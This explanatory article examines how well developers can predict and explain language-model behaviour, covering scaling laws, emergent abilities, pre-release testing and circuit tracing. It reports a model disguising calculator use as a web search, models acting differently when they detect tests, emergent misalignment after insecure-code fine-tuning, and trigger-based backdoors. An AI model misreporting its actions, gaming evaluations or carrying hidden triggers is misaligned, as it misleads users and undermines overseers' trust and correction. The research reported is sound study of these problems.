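# Whether developers can predict and explain the behaviour of their AI systems

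## What developers know about their models and what they say they do not know

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on such models. The companies that develop these models say publicly that they do not fully understand them, and people who warn that AI could kill all or nearly all humans often cite that admission.

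The admission raises three questions. How well can developers predict what their models will do and explain what the models have done? What does the answer imply for claims about extinction? How do the public and policymakers receive such claims? Prediction and explanation need separate treatment because a developer can sometimes manage one without the other, just as sailors used tables to predict the tides for centuries before Newton explained them.

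### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple mathematical operations on numbers that represent words. The output depends on the network's parameters, which are numbers that describe its internal connections. A large model has billions or even trillions of parameters, and researchers have no idea how to choose good values in advance, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. So they start with random values and train the model to predict the next word in passages from a large body of text. After each prediction, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. This cycle repeats trillions of times.

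The usual penalty for a prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An algorithm called the optimiser calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would lower the penalty, and moves the parameter that way. This procedure contains no rules about arithmetic, French grammar or honesty. If a model becomes good at arithmetic, it is because arithmetic helped to lower the penalty.

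Later stages of training use other objectives. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which covers the model's tests and safeguards, describes training by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. The model learns this way to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI says the data came from the public internet, partner organisations, users, and the company's own trainers and researchers. Filters remove some personal and harmful material.

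Developers write the architecture (the layout of the network), choose the data and set the objective, and the optimiser determines the rest. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write: "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that such systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his co-founder Chris Olah. He contrasts them with ordinary software. If a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, somebody programmed it to do so. But when a language model summarises a financial document and picks one word over another, no programmer made that choice, and there is no line of code to look up.

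### What developers can observe

Developers can read every parameter of a finished model and record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of someone's brain with an electrode on every neuron, but adds that all these numbers still do not amount to an explanation. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to develop an explanation from them. They look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to concepts people can recognise, and circuits, which are connected sets of features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

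Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. Semafor's *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) likens it to a scratchpad in English that people can follow. According to the article, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, does more of its reasoning outside the scratchpad, which leaves less for people to read.

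Developers also test how a model behaves before they release it to the public, a step called pre-release evaluation. Some tests measure skill, and others check whether the model will produce forbidden material or give in to a user who tries to trick it. Many tests are deliberately hard. OpenAI built one of its standard sets around conversations in which its existing models had not yet given ideal responses. It warns that error rates on that set do not represent average production traffic, which is the conversations and tasks that real users bring to a released model. That traffic is far more varied than any test suite, and most of it is mundane.

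A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a model sort tests from real conversations and then read its reasoning. The model seemed to judge largely by format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it will behave with users.

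### Levels of prediction

Whether developers can predict their models' behaviour depends on what they are trying to predict. A prediction here is a statement that someone can check later, made before a model is trained or released, about what the model will do or how often it will do it.

The broadest kind of prediction concerns average performance, such as a score over thousands of test questions. An average can stay about the same while the behaviour it summarises changes. OpenAI uses a test called HealthBench, which consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations with written marking criteria. GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% on it, and its predecessor, GPT-5.2, scored 63.3%. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 sought much less context from the user on one part of the test. Someone could have predicted the average score exactly without predicting this change.

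It is harder to predict how often a known behaviour will occur. Such a forecast needs a definition of the behaviour, a way to recognise it (often another model with written instructions, called a grader), and a set of conversations in which to count it. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.2, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and counted the replies that broke OpenAI's rules. It estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with its harassment policy even without the company's other safeguards, which means about 47 in every 100,000 would not. Williams and colleagues judge such forecasts by whether they correctly predicted a rise or fall from the previous model and, separately, by how close the predicted rate came to the real one.

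New behaviours and very rare ones are hard to forecast for different reasons. A new behaviour has not been defined yet, so no grader checks for it, and somebody has to search the outputs without knowing what they will find. A rare behaviour may be well defined and still not appear in testing. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A trial run of one million conversations has about a one in ten chance of including it, while a service that handles a hundred million would have about ten such failures on average.

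### Levels of explanation

People give at least three kinds of explanation for why a model behaved as it did, and they do not always say which kind they mean.

One kind of explanation traces a behaviour to the training examples or scoring rule that made it more likely. A developer can use this to decide what to change next time, though it may not show what the model computes when the behaviour occurs. An explanation by internal mechanism identifies the features and circuits that produced the output on a given occasion. The easiest explanation to get is the model's own stated reason, either in its chain of thought or in its answer to someone who asks. The value of a stated reason depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches the process that produced the behaviour. A stated reason can be fluent and plausible and still have played no part in producing the answer.

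Some versions of ChatGPT can search the web with a browser tool. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes cases in which the model used this tool as a calculator but presented the action as a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking". A user who saw the reply would reasonably assume that the model had looked something up.

The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1. Before then, OpenAI had no category for it and so no rate to forecast, and a test score averaged over thousands of questions would not have revealed it. Once OpenAI had a name and a grader for the behaviour, it could count how often it occurred. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI estimated the rates of a set of deceptive behaviours that included this one, under the label "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The behaviour had moved from the hardest level of prediction to the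 middle one, and OpenAI did not need a theory of why the model does it.

OpenAI classes calculator hacking as a form of reward hacking, which means behaviour that earns a high score in training without doing what the developer intended. This explains the habit by training only in outline. A full explanation of that kind would identify which scores rewarded the habit and on which tasks, but it would still not identify the activations that lead the model to open the browser for a sum, or how often users would see this happen. The model's own account is the least reliable explanation, because presenting the action as a search is the fault itself. Anyone who relied on that account would be wrong about what the model did, which can be checked immediately in the record of tool calls.

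A developer may be able to say how often its chatbot will pretend to search but have only a rough idea why. A team might also know that a scoring rule rewards the appearance of research without being able to say whether one reply in a thousand or one in a million will contain a pretended search.

### What developers have said

Developers have publicly admitted for some years that they do not fully understand their models, though the admissions do not all concern the same thing. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a summit in Geneva in 2024, "We certainly have not solved interpretability," according to a 2025 edition of the Axios column *Behind the Curtain*. His remark was about models' internal mechanisms.

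Amodei's essay is the fullest statement by the head of an AI company. "We do not understand how our own AI creations work," Amodei wrote, adding that this tends to startle outsiders and that they are right to be concerned. He compared training a model to growing a plant. Developers set the high-level conditions, like providing water, light and a trellis, but the result is hard to predict or explain. He argued that because developers cannot understand a model's internal mechanisms, they cannot meaningfully predict unintended harmful behaviours, and so struggle to rule them out. The calculator example suggests that prediction depends less on understanding those mechanisms when developers already know about a fault. Amodei was mainly worried about faults they do not know about, such as a tendency to deceive, for which a model's outward behaviour is poor evidence because deception involves concealment.

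The essay set a goal for Anthropic that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". This is more modest than full understanding, because it covers only detection, and only of most problems. Amodei's larger hope was for a kind of brain scan that would show a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, along with its other weaknesses, and he would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching that point within five to ten years. He feared that this might be too late, since he thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

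He also used the essay to argue for more research money, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and limits on chip exports to China, and he mentioned that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. The essay is good evidence of what a leading developer believed in 2025. These interests make it weaker evidence of how large the gap in understanding was, though they don't make the admission insincere.

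By 2026, some statements by developers were more directly about prediction. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had not caught these failures. OpenAI paused access to the model while it built new tests and safeguards.

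On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began to release Astra, Altman wrote on X: "AI is getting extremely capable; no one fully understands the consequences of this." *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quoted the line in a column on how little the companies understand of their own systems, and TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* noted that the same post called for caution. The consequences Altman mentions include what people, firms and governments will do with a powerful model, which nobody could work out from the model's parameters, however well they understood them. His admission is broader and vaguer than Amodei's, and it does not by itself mean that OpenAI cannot explain or predict what Astra does.

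VandeHei and Allen report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in a post on the same day that alignment auditing "is starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, for instance from interpretability. An alignment audit tries to find undesired or hidden behaviour in a model.

None of the companies disputes that the inner workings of their models are largely opaque, Axios reported in 2025, but they argue that people need not fully understand a technology to tame or trust it. A footnote in Amodei's essay lends this some support by listing economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain among the things that people understand in principle but not in detail. The strength of the argument depends on the behaviour. An insurer can price car accidents without explaining each crash because it has a long record of crashes, but a developer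 has no such record for a fault that has never occurred or that nobody has thought to look for.

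## Theory and training experiments: predicting what training will produce

Developers predict one thing about a future model very well, and it is the quantity that training directly lowers. A model's loss is the average of the penalty −log p over a body of text. As developers spend more computing power on training, the loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Its usual form is:

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

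Here L is the loss and C is the compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. The constant a sets how far above c the loss is for a model trained with little compute, and b sets how fast the loss falls towards c as compute increases. Researchers get these constants from experiments rather than theory. They train several small models, measure their losses, find the values of a, b and c that fit best, and use the fitted curve to predict the loss of a much bigger run.

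*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early and influential study, left out c and estimated b at about 0.054, which means that ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 12%. The curve could not continue forever, because two of the study's equations contradict each other at sizes far beyond those tested. The researchers expected their predictions to break down before that point.

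OpenAI used a scaling law to forecast GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code that was not in the training data. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted the law to smaller models, each trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results, and the model's actual final loss was very close to the forecast.

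Loss means little to users, so OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in HumanEval, a test of short Python programs. It based the forecasts on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and registered the forecasts before GPT-4's training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the one group that OpenAI published in detail and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI added that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". On a task called Hindsight Neglect, for instance, earlier models had scored worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

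This is strong evidence that a developer can forecast loss across a very large gap in scale, because OpenAI made its forecast before it knew the result. Outsiders cannot repeat the forecast because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute.

The method has worked less well for other developers. The 2020 study implied that developers should increase the number of parameters much faster than the amount of training text. A study two years later found that both should grow at the same rate, but by then developers who followed the earlier advice had trained large models on too little text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Small-Scale Experiments* and attribute much of the trouble with small models to poor tuning. Before a training run, developers must choose settings such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and small models are very sensitive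 to these choices. When the researchers tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Even then, they warn, small errors grow when developers extend the curve to much larger models.

### Scores on particular tasks

A model with a lower loss is generally better, but a developer cannot tell from the loss which tasks it will get better at. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed a 2024 study that had tested models of different sizes on 46 tasks. They checked whether each task score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, the pattern a forecaster would need. Scores on 18 of the tasks (39%) did. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated erratically,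 showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

The trend on a task could also change with the set-up. Two research groups trained models on the same body of text and tested them on the same set of common-sense questions. One group's models improved steadily as their loss fell, while the other's got better and then worse. The groups used different model designs and gave them different numbers of answer choices. A developer who sees a smooth trend in somebody else's experiment therefore has to check that it holds in their own. The 39% figure comes from one set of experiments, and the researchers present it as a finding about current practice, which better methods might improve.

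Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple soon reported much better results in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They predicted test scores directly from compute, without using the loss. Their formula is −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is the share of correct answers, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. They fitted it to smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve tests was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K.

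The two results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models in the same way and kept the ratio of text to parameters fixed, which removed many of the differences that had disrupted trends in the earlier experiments. When they fitted the formula, they also dropped any run that scored less than 5 points above guessing. This is statistically sensible, but it means their method is of little use for predicting abilities that small models do not yet have. They also extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7, compared with 1,000 in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast.

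Researchers have also tried to predict performance without formulas. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts how other neural networks will score, using their results so far in training. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. Its predictions come without an explanation of why one task improves and another levels off.

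Nearly all of this work concerns the early stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that later training on the tested tasks can make scores look more predictable. A developer may then learn less about the model's other abilities from forecasting those scores.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

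The tasks on which scores stay flat and then rise sharply have caused the most argument. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models' results. If they are right, the next large model might have a dangerous skill even though earlier tests showed no sign of it.

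Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text a model writes one at a time), and the model gets each token right with probability p. If the tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. That is about 11% at p = 0.8, 35% at 0.9 and 60% at 0.95, so a modest improvement on each token produces a large rise in the score.

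At p = 0.5, the chance of a perfect answer is about 0.1%. The model would usually score zero on a 100-question test, and a researcher might conclude that it could not do the task at all, even though it was getting half of each answer right.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this idea on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. When they added many more test questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first.

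So some surprises were avoidable. A developer who measures p in small models and sees it rising can estimate when exact answers will become common. But the calculation assumes that tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not really true. For many purposes the exact answer also matters, since a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number will not reach the intended account.

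It can also be hard to convert the smoother measure back into the one people care about. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that, on a word-unscrambling task, the number of token errors corresponds poorly with the number of exact answers. The paper also tests another smooth measure and concludes that the conversion would be too noisy for even a precise forecast of that measure to give a useful forecast of exact answers.

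Some jumps in ability remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on two large multiple-choice tests during training. Performance began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level, even when measured by the probability the model gave to the right answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the way Schaeffer and colleagues counted jumps in BIG-Bench. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would fall below their threshold for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

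Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that chance can also produce jumps. Researchers usually train one model of each size, from one set of random starting values. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from hundreds of different random starts to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of models in the successful group grew gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one model at each size might see a sudden jump.

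The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, so the scoring method could not explain them. A similar split appeared in a small language model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The researchers reset its final layer 80 times and trained each copy further on a mixture that included multiple-choice questions. Some copies never learned to answer in the right format, while others did at least as well as guessing. Copies of a model three times the size all learned the format. These models are small and the tasks are partly artificial. Nobody has trained a frontier model hundreds of times to see whether the same thing happens. If it does, a developer who can afford only one full training run should forecast the odds that the model will acquire a skill, because the result depends partly on chance.

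### A side effect that researchers did not expect

Researchers can at least test for skills on smaller models, but a model's general conduct can change because of training that seems unrelated to it. Betley, Warncke and colleagues studied one such effect in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Nature, 2026), having first reported it in a February 2025 preprint, *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned finished chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained them further on a smaller set of examples. In these examples, a user asked for code and the reply contained code with security holes.

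The training had the expected effect on the model's code. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, and the new version did so more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's press summary. But the new version also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, while the original gave none. Some of these answers claimed that AI should enslave humanity, and others contained harmful or violent advice.

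The researchers ran controls to find out what in the training caused this. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later study building on this work, reports that models trained on secure code did not change in this way, so practice at coding was not enough. Models trained on insecure code did not change either when the user had asked for it for an educational purpose, such as a class on computer security, so the apparent reason for writing the insecure code mattered more than the code itself.

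Researchers seem to have been poor at predicting that fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful tasks would produce broader misalignment. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) reports that AI safety experts failed to predict this effect in a pre-registered survey, one whose questions and plan were fixed in advance. This is a blog's second-hand account, so it deserves limited weight. But Betley and colleagues themselves describe the effect as unexpected, and they call for a science of alignment that can predict when and why such training causes misalignment.

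Rates such as the 20% figure depend on a small set of questions, on the model that judges the answers and on the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately in eight models and found that models with similar overall rates could behave badly in quite different ways.

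The effect also varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 openly available models, both very large. The effect grew stronger with size, so small models may give little warning of what will happen in larger ones. Models usually learned the task before their wider behaviour got worse, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task.

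### Explaining the effect and then forecasting it

Four months after the preprint, researchers at OpenAI proposed an internal mechanism for the effect, based on what they called persona features. A persona here is a general character that affects how a model answers on many subjects. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding as a broad misaligned persona driving the effect, whatever topic the training data covered. On this view, training on insecure code strengthens a bad character, which then shows up when someone asks for advice about a marriage or an investment. The account fits the educational control well, because helping a student with a class exercise is no sign of bad character.

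In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared activations before and after fine-tuning and found that training had shifted them in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. They also varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no convincing example. This suggests that the broad change is an easy way for the optimiser to lower the loss, though a failed search doesn't prove that there is no better way. In 2026, Nature Asia still said it was unclear how the behaviour spreads between tasks.

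An explanation offered after the event may be plausible but wrong, so it helps to see whether anyone can forecast the effects of training. To test this, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets and checked for 16 faults, such as flattery and deception. A forecaster sees the data, a description of the model and the name of a fault, and estimates the probability that training will increase the fault by more than harmless training would. The researchers kept the five most capable models for the final test, along with data the forecaster had not seen before. This puts the forecaster in the position of a developer who has studied older models and is about to train a stronger one.

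Leading AI models did badly when the researchers simply asked them for a forecast. The researchers scored the forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the fault increased than to a random case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5, and the leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. When the researchers asked a model to forecast the effect of training on itself, it did worse than guessing.

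Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the problem up. In their system, an AI auditor reads the training data and rates how consistently it pushes towards a given fault and how broadly it pushes towards bad behaviour of any kind. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often the fault arose in weaker models and how often the new model already shows it. The system reached an AUROC of 0.801, and the average squared error of its probabilities was 0.134. The fault increased in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster that answered "22%" every time would have an average squared error of about 0.17.

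The most useful signal was the breadth of the push towards bad behaviour. It correlated at 0.79 with the number of different faults that later appeared, and the formula relied on it far more than on whether the data matched the particular fault. The researchers had included it because of the persona explanation, so in this case an explanation helped improve a prediction.

The achievement is still modest. The system misjudged about three in ten cases on a test set balanced between increases and non-increases. Chen and colleagues measured faults with multiple-choice questions, which are only a rough guide to how a model behaves in conversation. When they used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions but showed little advantage in a broader behavioural audit. The method also needs someone to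 name the fault first, so it cannot warn of new faults, such as calculator hacking when it first appeared.

### Whether there are limits in principle

Some writers think AI systems would be hard to predict even with mature methods. In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball compares neural networks to markets and living organisms, which have an intricate order that nobody designed. Borrowing an idea from the scientist Stephen Wolfram, he suggests that such systems are computationally irreducible. This means that even someone who knows every rule and starting value must do as much computation as the system does to find out what it will do.

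If that is right, reading a model's parameters will never replace running the model. Developers already run the model in every pre-release evaluation, so irreducibility would matter more for the inputs they have not tried, since they cannot try them all, and for training runs, whose results nobody can know for certain without carrying them out.

The experiments already described show that the second limit is less strict than it sounds. OpenAI predicted the loss of GPT-4 with a ten-thousandth of the compute, and Chen and colleagues forecast the effects of fine-tuning by reading the data. Both forecasts give up detail. OpenAI could not have used the loss curve to predict what GPT-4 would write in answer to a given question. Irreducibility rules out a shortcut to every detail of a system, but a system with unpredictable details can still have very regular averages, as gases do. Ball accepts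 something close to this. He expects that engineers will make neural networks "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable", and doubts only that they will ever be perfectly so, which is why he objects to regulation that demands perfect explanations.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further and offers a proof that complete explanation is impossible. Cheng takes a full explanation of a language model to be a set of readable rules that covers its behaviour on every input. Such a set would be an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and turning their knowledge into if-then statements. Because expert systems are weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that the rules cannot exist, and that the abilities that make language models valuable are exactly the ones nobody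 can explain.

The proof fails at the comparison with expert systems. The rules engineers managed to write by hand were weaker than a language model, but a much longer set of rules might not be. A language model is itself a program on a digital computer, so someone could in principle write out every step as a rule. The list would do whatever the model does, but no human could read it.

Cheng's remaining argument relies on a theorem from other researchers that any explanation much simpler than the model must be wrong on some inputs. This is plausible, and it applies to most useful explanations. Cheng remarks that no geometrical term describes the shape of a watermelon exactly, but a grocer who thinks of watermelons as roughly oval can still stack them. Developers need to know which inputs a simple explanation gets wrong and how much harm follows, which the theorem does not cover. Cheng also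 sees value in partial explanations that narrow "the most dangerous blind spots", and argues that developers should limit what a model is allowed to do instead of trusting its training.

### The comparison with weather and with people

A common reply to such arguments is that people predict the weather and one another without a complete account of either. Weather forecasts do show that a prediction can be useful without capturing every detail, but they also depend on knowing the mechanism. Forecasters understand the physics of the atmosphere well. They run a simulation, far coarser than the real atmosphere, many times from slightly different starting points and report how often it rains.

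AI developers do something similar when they extrapolate from small models or replay old conversations with a new model. But they train few large models and change the training recipe each time, so they get less feedback than weather forecasters, who find out every day whether they were right. Developers also face a problem that doesn't arise with the atmosphere, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it.

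People are a closer example of prediction without a known mechanism. In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater and Simon Myers observe that people decide whether to trust a colleague without inspecting the brain's around 100 billion neurons. They ask each other for reasons, pose hypothetical cases and notice when an answer contradicts an earlier one. The reasons people give are often wrong, because they have little access to the processes behind their own choices and make up plausible explanations afterwards. Social life still works because people test what others tell them. Chater and Myers propose that users treat AI systems the same way, and continue to do so after release.

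They also point out that the comparison is weaker for language models, because people can guess at one another's goals by relying on similar bodies, a common evolutionary history and much shared experience, which they don't have with a model. The insecure-code experiment shows how badly intuition can fail here, since few people would expect a programmer who picked up careless habits at work to begin recommending the enslavement of humanity. The persona explanation makes the result look more human in hindsight, because people do treat bad conduct in one area as a sign of character. But the experts in the survey had the same human intuitions beforehand and still did not predict the result.

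Chater and Myers warn that a capable system might pass every conversational check and still be unreliable or be trying to deceive. Betley and colleagues created a simple version of this problem by training models to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. The resulting models gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a user who never included it could question them at length and find nothing wrong.

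## Experiments that look inside models

Researchers may never find a hidden trigger just by talking to a model, so they also try to interpret its activations. Between March 2025 and July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published three methods for doing this. They tested each method by changing a model's activations and checking whether its output changed as they expected.

These tests matter because a pattern in the activations can track a concept without affecting the model's answer. Similarly, a thermometer's needle tracks the temperature of a room, but moving the needle doesn't heat the room.

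### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Other layers, called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), work on one token at a time using many units called neurons.

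A single neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing*. This makes it hard to understand a model by studying one neuron at a time. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons represented three concepts, using the activations (1, 0) for cricket, (0, 1) for tax and (0.7, 0.7) for Portugal. The first neuron would respond to both cricket and Portugal, but a researcher could still tell the three concepts apart by looking at both neurons together, as long as the concepts rarely came up at once.

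Researchers try to recover such concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate neural network that learns to approximate an activation h as a sum of features, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ. Each d is a fixed pattern across the activations, and each f is a number giving that pattern's strength. Training pushes the sum to match h closely while keeping nearly all the f's at zero, so only a few features account for each activation. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They name each feature afterwards by reading the passages of text in which it is most active. Many features match concepts people recognise, but the autoencoder can fail to learn a feature for a concept that matters.

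### Circuit tracing

A sparse autoencoder can list the features present at one point in a model, but it doesn't show how one feature leads to another. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in March 2025, is meant to map those connections. It uses a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to reproduce the output of a model's MLP layers from their input. Only a few of the transcoder's features are active at a time, and researchers can use them in place of the layers' computation.

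The researchers replace the MLP layers with these features and study the resulting "replacement model". The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on the average token.

To trace one answer, the researchers draw a graph of the features that were active and the links between them. The strength of the link from a source feature to a target feature is:

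A = a × w

Here, a is how active the source feature is on this prompt, and w is the weight of the connection. The links into a feature add up to its total input, so the graph shows how much each source contributed. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so software removes the least important ones, and the researchers group features with similar meanings by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku correctly completed with "Austin". Haiku might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data, or worked out the state first and then the capital. The graph contained both kinds of route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital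 to make "Austin" more likely. Some Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened while the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals.

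The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt and turned the Texas features down and the California features up, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned only Dallas, so this is good evidence that Haiku's answer depended on an intermediate step that represented the state.

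Some results surprised the researchers, including evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme before writing the second line of a couplet. They had expected it to write word by word and settle on a rhyme only at the end. But features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found features for a planned rhyme in about half the poems they examined.

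The method also helped to explain why Haiku sometimes invents answers, a fault that ordinary users encounter. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, describes features that are active by default and lead Haiku to decline questions. Features for a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, suppress them. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, Haiku claimed that "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, plays chess. Haiku can also invent an answer without any intervention when it recognises a name but has no other information about the person. If this account is right, invented answers should be more common for half-familiar names than for unfamiliar ones, which a developer could check without looking inside the model.

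### How much circuit tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The prompts were not a random sample of what people ask, so the estimate does not mean that researchers understand a quarter of Haiku's behaviour. Anthropic also reported that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of tens of words.

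Some of the gaps come from the replacement model. Its reconstruction of Haiku's MLP outputs had a normalised error of 21.7%. On an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, in a test that excluded the tokens easiest for the original to predict. When studying a single prompt, the researchers add "error nodes", corrections that make the replacement's output match the original's exactly but have no interpretation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with jumbled letters, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the jumbled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

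The method also copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced this answer back to the letter B but left out how Haiku identified 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on attention.

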